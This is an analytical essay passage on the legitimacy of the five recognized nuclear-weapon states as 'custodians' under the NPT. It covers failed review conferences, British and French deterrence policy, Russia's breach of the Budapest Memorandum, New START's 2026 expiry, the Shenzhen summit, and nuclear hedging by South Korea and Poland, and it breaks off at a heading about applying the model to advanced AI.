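Most states that object to the hierarchy have stayed inside the NPT and have no plans to build a bomb. Their largest group is the Non-Aligned Movement, which arose because many Asian, African and other states refused to join either Cold War bloc. In 1998 its ministers called for talks on eliminating nuclear weapons in phases, within a fixed period. This demand suited both the states that wanted nobody to have nuclear weapons and India, which supported it weeks after testing its own.

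The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered at that year's review conference, calls for efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons to be accompanied by "simultaneous efforts aimed at nuclear disarmament". Speaking for the movement in another committee the same day, Indonesia said that all parties have an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Non-nuclear states can therefore resist new inspections or export controls by pointing out that disarmament has not happened. Some governments make this argument on principle, while others find it a convenient defence of their own nuclear plans.

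In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which makes no exception for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, and the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) told its members that it had not put enough pressure on those states to disarm.

### Three review conferences without an outcome

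Non-nuclear states can press their complaints at the NPT's review conferences, and for a time this seemed to work. In 2000 the five recognized nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, which an opinion article in InDepthNews calls a solemn commitment and not an aspiration. In 2010 the parties agreed on a long list of actions, but they have not agreed on a final document since.

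At the 2015 NPT review conference, Arab states wanted to set a date for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The United States, supported by Britain and Canada, refused to accept the final document, largely because Israel, which is not a party to the NPT, objected. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied.

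The 2026 failure was more complicated. The final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American delegates insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and never put the text to the meeting. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that the draft might have failed even without the dispute over Iran, since Russia had also disputed passages on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia.

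Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. This helps correct the idea that angry non-nuclear states have been wrecking the meetings. But the 2015 dispute over the Middle East was more than regional, because Arab states were asking for the implementation of the resolution that had accompanied the treaty's indefinite extension twenty years earlier.

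Agreement is still possible when tension is high. Chatham House notes that in 1985, with nuclear arsenals near their Cold War peak, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to get an agreed document.

Disarmament did not decide the result in 2026, but it produced many of the complaints. In *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026), campaigners told delegates that none of the five could credibly claim to be meeting its duty to negotiate. Their main charges were that:

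- New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February with no replacement;
- China was enlarging its arsenal, and France had announced that it would do the same;
- the five were holding no disarmament negotiations and were each spending tens of billions of dollars on modernising their weapons;
- the United States had threatened to resume nuclear testing;
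- states without nuclear weapons still had no general, legally binding promise that nobody would use such weapons against them.

In *The Gas Lights Are On and the Match is Lit*, an editorial for a disarmament campaign, Acheson (2026) described the opening debate as full of warnings from non-nuclear states but strangely lacking in urgency.

The drafting shows the hierarchy more clearly than the speeches do. Although the United States, Russia and China accused one another in public, Arms Control Today reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the removed or weakened passages covered the urgency of disarmament, criticism of growing arsenals, and a successor to New START. The text also lost the principle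 that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. Criticism of stationing nuclear weapons on allies' territory was cut too, so the protected states that Singh had complained about also escaped criticism.

When the United States tried to delete support for the treaty banning nuclear tests from the draft, a large majority succeeded in keeping it in. But the other parties had made major concessions to get a document, and none was issued. Ireland, speaking for a group that includes Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, said that many non-nuclear states had shown "considerable flexibility" and that it had expected more from the nuclear-weapon states.

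BASIC, a nuclear policy think tank, argues in *A Broken Bargain* that governments increasingly treat the NPT's linked obligations as separate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states against this, saying it was wrong to assume others would keep their promises if the five neglected theirs.

North Korea is the only state so far to announce that it was leaving the NPT, in 2003, and it wanted its own bomb. If acceptance depended mainly on the disarmament pledge, three failed conferences and growing arsenals should have driven out some of the states that complain most, such as Ireland and Mexico. They have stayed, probably because they do not want the bomb and do not want their neighbours to have it. Their continued membership is therefore poor evidence that they approve of the five nuclear-weapon states.

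The last draft of 2026 included one step towards making the five nuclear-weapon states answer for their conduct. Delegates at the next conference, in 2031, would have held structured, in-person discussions of those states' national reports. When the draft failed, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia, China and Iran blocked the proposal.

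## What do Britain and France show about second-rank custodians?

The NPT puts Britain and France in the same legal class as the United States and Russia, although their arsenals are roughly a twentieth of the size. The PIR Center's *Additional Infographics for Chapter 2* gives SIPRI's estimates for January 2025, which include retired warheads:

| State | Total warheads |
|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 |
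| United States | 5,177 |
| China | 600 |
| France | 290 |
| Britain | 225 |

In January 2026 the United States and Russia still had more than 5,000 nuclear warheads each, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*. China had about 620, according to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026). That is more than Britain and France have together.

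These numbers do not affect the legal status of the five, which depends on the treaty's cut-off date. The British and French record is therefore a good test of how much formal rank helps a custodian that lacks the power to match it.

### Britain's dependence on the United States

When Truman spoke of "trustees" in August 1945, he had some reason to include Britain. Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to pool their work on the bomb. Neither country would use it against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. In July 1945, Britain consented to the bombing of Japan, as the agreement required.

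The partnership ended soon after the war. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing secret atomic data with any foreign country, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the secret Quebec Agreement when they voted. Less than a year after Truman's broadcast, the act had left the United States as the sole trustee instead of one of three. In 1948 Britain also gave up its right to be asked before the Americans used the bomb.

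Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. An official later recalled the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, saying that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack" on top of it. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 Congress amended the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

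Under that rule, an ally earned American help by first building a bomb without it. The NPT's cut-off date, agreed ten years later, was meant to remove this kind of reward.

At Nassau in December 1962, Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Macmillan assigned the force to NATO except where "supreme national interests" were at stake. Margaret Thatcher bought Polaris's successor, Trident, on similar terms in the early 1980s. Britain builds the submarines and warheads, and only the prime minister can authorise their use, but the missiles come from a shared stock that the United States maintains in Georgia.

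Britain still depends on the United States for its nuclear forces. It will spend £15 billion during the current Parliament on a "sovereign" warhead programme, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Britain commits £15 billion to sovereign nuclear warhead programme* (2026), but the new warhead has to fit the American missile. The government is also buying 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry American B61-12 bombs, according to a Times summary in nuclear-news' *What's in Keir Starmer's defence investment plan?* (2026). Britain can fire its missiles without American permission but would struggle to maintain the force for long without American help.

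### France's independence

France tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960. President Charles de Gaulle thought no country could count on another to risk destruction on its behalf. He refused Kennedy's offer of Polaris missiles after Nassau, and in 1966 he took French forces out of NATO's integrated command. France rejoined the command in 2009, but the French defence ministry's *La dissuasion nucléaire française* confirms that France still stays out of NATO's nuclear planning, in which Britain takes part.

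De Gaulle's government also refused to sign the NPT, though it told the General Assembly in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed. France stayed out until 1992 without losing rank.

An independent nuclear arsenal is expensive. France designs its own missiles and warheads and recycles its own stock of uranium and plutonium. It also needs a national programme to make tritium, a gas used in the warheads, because half of any stock decays every 12 years, according to the French defence ministry. Yet Richard Ullman, an American political scientist, reported in 1989 that American officials had secretly guided French weapon designers since the 1970s, partly by telling them when they were on the wrong track.

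### Two justifications, and two increases

British governments justify their nuclear weapons mainly by pointing to Britain's conduct and its service to NATO. They call Britain a "responsible" nuclear-weapon state with a minimum force that defends the whole alliance. There was evidence for this after the Cold War, when Britain cut its stockpile heavily, gave up every delivery system except Trident, and announced in 1998 that its submarines would normally need several days' notice to fire.

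In March 2021 Boris Johnson's government raised the ceiling on Britain's nuclear stockpile from 225 warheads to 260, abandoning a promised reduction to 180 by the mid-2020s. SIPRI still estimated the actual stockpile at 225 in January 2025. But the government had also stopped publishing the number of warheads and missiles it had ready for use, citing new threats in technology and doctrine. This made it harder for outsiders to check what Britain did next.

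French governments appeal first to sovereignty. The French defence ministry says the president's unique responsibility for nuclear weapons is legitimate because the president is directly elected. Election makes the president accountable to French voters, but not to Poles or Algerians, who might also suffer the consequences of a French decision.

At the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron called the French nuclear force a precious legacy "of which we are the custodians" (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, 2026, in the translation Fried uses). Truman had claimed to hold the bomb in trust for mankind, whereas Macron was describing a force inherited from earlier French governments, which France would maintain for its own benefit and also use to help protect Europe.

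In the same speech he ordered an increase in the number of warheads, without saying how large, and said that France would no longer publish figures. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* calls the increase the first since 1992. France had cut its arsenal from more than 540 warheads to about 290, and had kept to a cap of 300 for nearly two decades. CSIS compares the new secrecy to Britain's in 2021.

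Macron gave several reasons, including better missile defences, the spread of nuclear weapons and the chance of France's adversaries acting together. The French defence ministry maintains France still keeps its arsenal at the lowest level the international situation allows. That may be true, but France alone decides what the situation allows, and other states can no longer compare its judgement with a published number.

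Macron also said that to be free, a country must be feared. Jaswant Singh made much the same argument for India in 1998, and Poland or South Korea could make it now. France's best reply is that it can protect its neighbours so they do not need their own bombs. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) lists preventing proliferation among the aims of his policy. How well the policy does this depends on what France has offered.

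### Northwood and "forward deterrence"

The offer began with Britain. In the *Northwood Declaration* (2025), agreed on 10 July, the two governments said that their nuclear forces "are independent, but can be coordinated" and that there is "no extreme threat to Europe that would not prompt a response" by both. They did not define an extreme threat or say that the response would be nuclear. A Nuclear Steering Group, led by the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office, would coordinate nuclear policy, capabilities and operations.

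This was a bigger change than the cautious wording suggests. IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025) points out that Britain had never publicly considered such coordination with any country except the United States, and that France had never publicly said it could coordinate its nuclear forces with anyone. The group first met in Paris that December. British officials then watched Operation Poker, a demonstration of France's nuclear air force that no foreign officials had attended before, according to the UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025). In October 2026 British Typhoon fighters joined a French nuclear exercise for the first time, as the Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026) records. The group met again the next month, in London.

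At Île Longue, Macron extended part of this to other European countries under the name *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. The terms were:

- Partners can join French nuclear exercises and support French nuclear operations with conventional forces.
- France may send parts of its strategic air force to their territory when circumstances call for it.
- France will not share the decision to use the weapons, or the planning or execution of that decision.
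- France alone will define its vital interests, and it gives no guarantee "in the strict sense".

Macron named Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as partners, and the French defence ministry has since added Norway. IFRI, a French research institute, notes that the English version of the speech refers to a "temporary" deployment of aircraft, while the French version implies that the aircraft would go only in a crisis. It also notes that he did not explicitly mention sending warheads abroad.

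The lack of a guarantee is less serious than it looks. Macron said that other nuclear alliances give no strict guarantee either, and NATO's founding treaty does let each member decide what action it thinks necessary. But the United States has backed its promise for decades with troops and bombs in Europe. France is asking its neighbours to rely on a smaller force with less presence on their soil, and its next president may think differently. For that reason Macron presented the offer as an addition to NATO's nuclear mission.

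### Prestige, a seat or influence?

Britain and France say they keep nuclear weapons to deter attack, and there is no reason to doubt that this is a large part of why they do. But deterrence does not explain what they gain from being recognised as nuclear-weapon states, since India and Israel have nuclear deterrents without that recognition. The benefits usually suggested are prestige, a place in major negotiations and real influence over the larger powers.

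There is good evidence that prestige matters to the leaders themselves. Tony Blair admitted in his memoirs that he saw the force of the practical case against Trident, but thought giving it up would be "too big a downgrading of our status as a nation" and too big a risk. Evidence that other countries are impressed is much harder to find. Few governments take Germany or Japan less seriously than Britain for lacking nuclear weapons.

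The seat people usually have in mind is a permanent one on the UN Security Council. Britain and France got theirs in 1945, years before either had tested a nuclear weapon, so the bomb did not earn them their seats, though it may make those seats harder to challenge. India has not gained a permanent seat since its 1998 nuclear tests.

It did earn them a place in the meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states. Britain hosted the first in London in September 2009, to discuss building confidence on the way to disarmament, and the five have met irregularly since. The French defence ministry describes the talks as a way to limit misunderstanding and escalation. In 2015 the five published a glossary of nuclear terms, after China led the work on it. In January 2022, while France was coordinating the group, their leaders jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".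 Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and was soon making nuclear threats.

The meetings have not limited any member's arsenal. The five cooperated more effectively in removing disarmament commitments from the 2026 review conference's draft. Britain and France are equal members of this group, but so far it has done more to protect its members' privileges than to hold them to their duties.

Influence over the larger powers is harder to judge. In 1956 Britain had been a nuclear power for four years, and American financial pressure still forced it to abandon its invasion of Egypt. The test ban of 1963 is better evidence of influence. Macmillan had pressed Kennedy for years to pursue one, and Britain negotiated it alongside the two superpowers, which it would hardly have done without weapons of its own to test. Britain and France also kept their forces out of the American and Soviet arms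 treaties, although Moscow had wanted to count them.

But they could not preserve those treaties. Even though France has nuclear weapons, Macron complained at Île Longue that European security had depended on Cold War agreements that others negotiated and then abandoned without consulting the Europeans. His complaint is mostly fair. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States and Russia ended in 2019 had banned missiles that threatened Europe.

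France has more influence over its neighbours. Macron offered them a dialogue on deterrence in 2020, and CSIS notes that few took it up publicly. By 2026 eight had joined. French policy had changed a little, but Russia had invaded Ukraine and the Europeans had become less sure of the United States. Second-rank custodians seem to gain influence when their neighbours begin to doubt the first-rank one.

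### Left out at Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers as a group. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Britain and France, which had endorsed that statement with them in 2022, were not there. Bonnie Glaser, in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*, argues that the meeting reinforced a view Beijing has long promoted, in which three powers manage international security and everyone else is "on the sidelines".

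The same day, European leaders held a meeting in Berlin of the Coalition of the Willing, which Britain and France had set up in 2025 to support Ukraine. Schmitz describes the meeting as a kind of counter-summit in *Merz lästert über „Bildtermin" in China*. "A Yalta format will not bring peace," the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said afterwards, as quoted in Euronews' *Europe rejects 'Yalta 2.0' for Ukraine after Trump meets Putin and Xi* (2026). He was referring to the February 1945 conference at which Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled much of Europe's future. He also insisted that Ukraine and Europe must take part in any peace process, according to Enikos' *Μερτς κατά Τραμπ, Πούτιν και Σι* (2026).

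Two days later El Plural's *Europa cierra filas para que Trump, Xi y Putin no decidan su* (2026) still described fears of a new Yalta. Others were less worried by then, since the summit had produced no deal on Ukraine. Euronews' *Off the Record* (2026) called the outcome a "political nothingburger".

Merz's objection was about who should decide Ukraine's future. It did not rely on British or French nuclear rank, and his own country has no nuclear weapons. The comparison with Yalta is also awkward for Britain, which took part in that conference before anyone had tested a nuclear bomb. It was not invited to Shenzhen, though by then it had nuclear weapons and legal status as a nuclear-weapon state. Other countries' recognition of that status for Britain and France did not oblige the three largest powers to include them.

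Britain and France may not want a seat in such talks if they led to a treaty. Russia has long demanded that any further limits cover British and French warheads, and both governments have answered that their forces are already as small as they can safely be. Macron did suggest that future negotiations might involve the United States and China and cover nuclear forces "on an equitable basis". CSIS finds the phrase deliberately ambiguous. France, which has about 290 warheads, could take it to mean that the others should reduce their arsenals first.

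## When does a custodian's own conduct cost it the claim?

In 1977 Bull described what great powers can do for international order. In "The Great Irresponsibles?", published in the summer of 1980, he doubted that either superpower was fit to do it. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and President Carter had then asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Hoffmann (1986), in *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations*, recalls that Bull had welcomed détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, as a time when the superpowers were working out rules for their rivalry, but by 1980 much of that cooperation had stopped.

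On Hoffmann's reading, Bull thought that neither superpower, nor the two together, could claim to be "trustees for mankind", mostly because of the kind of countries they were. The United States had a peculiar past and a habit of preaching its own vision to others. Both superpowers depended too little on the world economy and were absorbed in their own affairs, as very large societies tend to be. Both also believed, almost by instinct, that good intentions could cancel the threat posed by their superior power. Truman's "sacred trust" speech is a fair example of that belief. Bull hoped that Western Europe might take on part of the role, but Hoffmann thought the Europeans lacked both the capacity and the will.

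It seems better to judge custodians by what they do than by their size or national character, and to allow that they can regain standing as well as lose it. If size and character were the problem, better behaviour could not fix it, but the 1980s suggest that this view was too gloomy. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and in 1987 they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union had to change a good deal first, but it was still a very large society.

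### From a breach to an exit

Conduct matters because, on Loke's account, other states grant great powers their status in return for managing order. According to *Contemporary Great Power Relations*, these states can expect great powers to avoid war with one another, settle other states' crises before they spread, and lead on common problems. Nobody expects a perfect record; Loke quotes Bull on the great powers' "intermittent assumption" of responsibility.

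From this one can work out how a custodian might lose its claim:

1. It breaks a promise, or stops doing a job that others relied on it to do.
2. Other states complain in public, often by quoting its own earlier words.
3. They stop deferring to it. They vote against it, refuse new burdens, or no longer give it the benefit of the doubt.
4. They hedge, by finding another protector or keeping the means to build the technology themselves, or they leave the arrangement.

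A custodian's misconduct does not automatically lead other states to complain, stop deferring to it, and leave the arrangement. A complaint needs a standard, so a custodian that has promised little is hard to accuse. States that want to stop deferring need something to withhold, such as a vote or a signature. The sequence is most likely to stop before the last step, because a state will leave only if it expects to be better off outside.

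Hedging is also ambiguous evidence, because the technical work is the same whatever the government's motive. Hoffmann notes that Bull blamed the superpowers' constant arms race for encouraging other states to become nuclear powers. A government might seek nuclear weapons because it no longer thinks the custodians deserve their privilege, because it fears them, or because it wants what they have.

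### Russia's promise to Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads and join the NPT. In return, the United States, Russia and Britain signed the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994) in Budapest on 5 December. Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022) reproduces the text, in which the three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to threaten or use force against it. Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum* also lists promises not to use economic coercion and to consult one another.

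In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Custodians rarely put so much in writing for a single state that is giving up nuclear weapons. Russia broke the promise in 2014, when it annexed Crimea. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October, and Russia broke the promise again in February 2022, when it invaded the rest of the country.

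Russian officials have denied that this was a breach. Putin suggested in March 2014 that the revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state, with which Russia had signed no agreements. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later argued that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. Both defences fail, because a change of government does not cancel a country's agreements, and the promises about borders and force are separate from the one about nuclear weapons.

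The American and British position is less clear-cut. Neither country attacked Ukraine, and neither had promised to fight for it. They had given "assurances", a word American negotiators chose because it was weaker than "guarantees". They have since sent Ukraine a great deal of military aid. Still, another government considering giving up its weapons in return for assurances would notice that one signatory attacked Ukraine and the other two did not send troops to stop it.

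Russia also used its nuclear weapons to keep others out of the war. On the day of the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. Three days later he ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert, and that September he said he was not bluffing about his readiness to use all available weapons. The usual justification for letting five states keep the bomb is that it prevents wars of conquest, but Putin was using it to protect one. A nuclear threat is not by itself a departure from how custodians behave, since deterrence has always relied on threats.

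On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, for a resolution that deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine and condemned its nuclear alert. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared the threat or use of nuclear weapons inadmissible.

Other states also became less willing to give Russia its customary place. In November 2023 Russia lost its seat on the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the ban on those weapons, for the first time since the body was founded. Russia had once taken the seat for granted, but now had to seek votes to regain it. China promised to support its candidacy in a joint statement, which Russia sent to other governments in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note Verbale dated 15 May 2025* (2025).

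States that hedged mostly turned to another custodian. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Russia's breach therefore made American custodianship more attractive rather than discrediting custodianship in general, at least until Europeans began to doubt the United States too and some of them turned to France.

Ukraine had more reason than any other state to conclude that giving up nuclear weapons was a mistake. Days before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky warned that his country might come to doubt the decisions of 1994. In October 2024 he said he had told Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, then quickly explained that it had chosen NATO and was not building a bomb. Ukraine is still a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT.

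### Limits that ran out

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026. UN Secretary-General Guterres pointed out in *Statement by the Secretary-General* (2026) that the two arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Former officials from both countries and Europe expressed the same concern in the Arms Control Association's *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe* (2026).

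The United States and Russia let New START expire without replacing it. This did not breach the treaty, which allowed only one extension of up to five years, and they had used that in 2021. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023, which ended the exchange of data, though it said it would keep to the limits. Putin later offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired, and Trump did not follow this up, according to Dawn's *Last US-Russia nuclear treaty ends in 'grave moment' for world*. The offer would have been a small concession for Russia, since it did not restore inspections, but it would have given the two sides a year to negotiate.

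The expiry matters for custodianship because the limits were the best evidence that the two largest nuclear powers were restraining themselves. Without the limits, each could add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles, according to an expert estimate cited by the Arms Control Association, and neither would have to disclose the increase.

China had never accepted a written limit on its nuclear arsenal, so it broke none by enlarging it. SIPRI's estimate of that arsenal rose from about 320 warheads in 2020 to about 620. Chinese governments have long told other states that they keep their nuclear forces at the minimum their security requires but, as with France, outsiders have no say in what that minimum is.

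American statements about nuclear testing pose a different problem, because the United States has not acted on them so far. In October 2025 Trump announced that the country would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others. His energy secretary said a few days later that this did not mean nuclear explosions. American officials have since accused China of carrying out a prohibited test, and the two governments have discussed the accusation quietly at international meetings. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992. It signed the test ban treaty in 1996 but never ratified it. A threat to test does less harm than a test, but the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had promised a test ban in 1995 to win the NPT's indefinite extension, so other parties to the treaty had some reason to hear the announcement as a threat to break part of that bargain.

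Of these four cases, only Russia's treatment of Ukraine clearly broke a specific written promise. In the other three, governments did things that are hard to defend under the NPT's general duty to negotiate disarmament, but that no text plainly forbade. This helps explain why 141 states could agree on a resolution about Ukraine, while arguments over arsenals tend to end with governments blaming each other.

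Much of that blame comes from the custodians themselves. In their joint statement of May 2025, Russia and China said that nuclear-weapon states "bear special responsibility" for international security and regretted that not all five acted on it. They objected to American missile defence plans, to military alliances expanding near other nuclear states' borders, and to the stationing of nuclear weapons on allies' territory. Russia had itself announced in 2023 that it would station such weapons in Belarus. They also declared that no state should seek security at the expense of others, although Russia had invaded Ukraine more than three years earlier and was still fighting there.

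Xi and Putin tried again a year later. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026) reports that they criticised Washington for letting New START expire and warned of a return to the "law of the jungle". Such accusations are weak evidence that other countries have lost faith in the United States, because rivals would make them anyway. But they show that both governments expect the language of responsibility to have some influence on their audience.

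### Shenzhen and the statement of January 2022

Six months after that complaint, the three governments presented themselves as partners. At Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States, Russia and China were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He was right in one sense, since the three own roughly nine-tenths of the world's warheads and so are well placed to reduce the number. Owning those weapons gives them a duty to negotiate, but it is a poor reason to trust them more than anyone else.

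The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) quotes Putin as saying that the three countries held "joint responsibility" for peace as victors in the Second World War. Xi also invoked the victory. Victory helped the permanent members get their veto in 1945, but it is no evidence of how they have behaved since, and it would also entitle Britain to a place at Shenzhen.

Their declaration, as published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The nuclear point comes last, after UN reform, oil products and the International Criminal Court. It only repeats the Reagan–Gorbachev formula and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, with no limits on weapons and no date. Lotz (2026) points out in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that denuclearisation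 had been Trump's stated goal.

In some ways the five leaders had promised more in their statement of 3 January 2022:

| | January 2022 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Russia, China, Britain, France | United States, Russia, China |
| Nuclear war | "cannot be won and must never be fought" | The same words |
| Disarmament | Commitment to NPT duties, including Article VI | Not mentioned |
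| Targeting | Assurance that their weapons are not aimed at one another or any other state | Not mentioned |
| Next step | Continued diplomacy, without a new forum | A dialogue among the three, without a date |
| Limits on weapons | None | None |

Governments reading the Shenzhen declaration know that Russia invaded Ukraine soon after the 2022 statement, so the repeated sentence carries less weight than it did in 1985, when it opened the way to real negotiations. It still has some value, because Russia and China cited the 2022 statement in 2025 and called on everyone who had endorsed it to keep to it, and other governments could ask the same of them. Russia has also not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, though nobody outside the Kremlin can tell whether the statement had anything to do with that.

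The omission of disarmament seems more telling. Disarmament is the custodians' side of the NPT exchange, but at Shenzhen the three leaders mentioned only preventing proliferation, which restricts other states. Xi spoke separately of eventually destroying all nuclear weapons and of adhering to the NPT, but neither point was included in the joint text.

In the same declaration, the three leaders insisted on immunity for state officials and warned the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, not to abuse its jurisdiction. They wanted the role of responsible great powers but objected to a court that might judge how one of them had performed it. Jonathan Eyal, of the British think tank RUSI, told reporters that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". Friedmann, in a doctoral thesis on responsible great powers, calls it paradoxical to equate greatness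 with responsibility if responsibility means being accountable for one's obligations, because a great power wants others to recognise its own standards as equal to theirs.

The promised dialogue could still matter, mainly because earlier talks had stopped. Washington broke off its strategic talks with Moscow after the invasion, and China declined to continue nuclear talks with the United States after one meeting in November 2023, citing American arms for Taiwan. Xi's published remarks at Shenzhen also omitted China's usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump told Fox News that morning that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to its own build-up, which he called "a hard thing to do". It sounds as if China may still be setting the condition in private.

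### Why the arrangement has survived

Despite this record, states have not been leaving the NPT. Only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal, in 2003, long before any of these events. Ukraine and Iran have both stayed in the treaty, even though nuclear-armed states attacked them while they were forgoing nuclear weapons under it. Iran attended the 2026 review conference as a party, although its politicians have often threatened to leave.

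This is strong evidence against the idea that bad conduct by custodians soon destroys the arrangement. But Ireland and Mexico show that states can stay in it without approving of it. States that have come to dislike the arrangement may stay because they have no alternative.

Collapse would be easy to recognise, because several states would withdraw or start building bombs, or suppliers would stop asking for inspections. A loss of legitimacy shows in smaller refusals, such as adverse votes and an unwillingness to accept new burdens. The three failed review conferences are not very good evidence of it, since the custodians and their quarrels caused much of the failure. UN votes are better evidence. In November 2024 a General Assembly committee voted by 144 to 3 to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, with only France, Russia and Britain against. Most governments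 evidently thought the subject should not be left to the states that own the weapons.

Conduct therefore seems to quickly affect what states say and how they vote. Russia was no weaker on 2 March 2022 than it had been two weeks earlier, so realists cannot easily explain the General Assembly's vote by a change in power. Realists can better explain why members stay in the treaty, since that has depended mostly on interests such as fear of a neighbour's bomb.

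But each state's interest in staying depends partly on whether it expects others to stay. If South Korea built a bomb, Japan would have a new reason to consider building one, whatever it thought of the United States. An arrangement with little goodwill behind it can therefore last for decades and then lose several members in a short time. One withdrawal in more than fifty years does not rule this out, because no state with an advanced economy and nervous neighbours has yet withdrawn.

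### South Korea and Poland

South Korea is the most likely to do so, judging by opinion surveys. The Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, found that about 56 per cent of the public favoured a South Korean bomb in 2010 and about 76 per cent in 2025. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 71 per cent in favour in December 2021. When respondents had to choose, 67 per cent preferred South Korean weapons and 9 per cent preferred American ones stationed in the country.

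These large majorities are poor evidence for the effect of recent custodian misconduct. Most of the support existed before the invasion of Ukraine and the end of New START. North Korea was also a growing threat throughout the period, as it went on testing bombs and missiles. And survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, whereas building a bomb could bring sanctions on a country that depends on trade. The people who would have to deal with those consequences are more cautious. When CSIS surveyed South Korean officials, scholars and other specialists in 2024, only about a third were in favour.

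In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own weapons if the North Korean threat grew worse. That April, the United States agreed to form a joint group with South Korea to discuss nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT.

Poland's debate is newer and more plainly about whether a custodian will keep its word. In March 2025, after Trump cast doubt on American protection, Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should pursue opportunities related to nuclear weapons. President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station some of its nuclear weapons in Poland. Neither man announced a Polish weapons programme, and a year later Poland joined Macron's forward deterrence scheme.

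Both governments hedged by asking custodians for more protection, a far less drastic step than leaving the NPT. This bargaining works only while the custodian has more protection to offer and the ally still believes in it.

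## Does the nuclear model of custody fit advanced AI?

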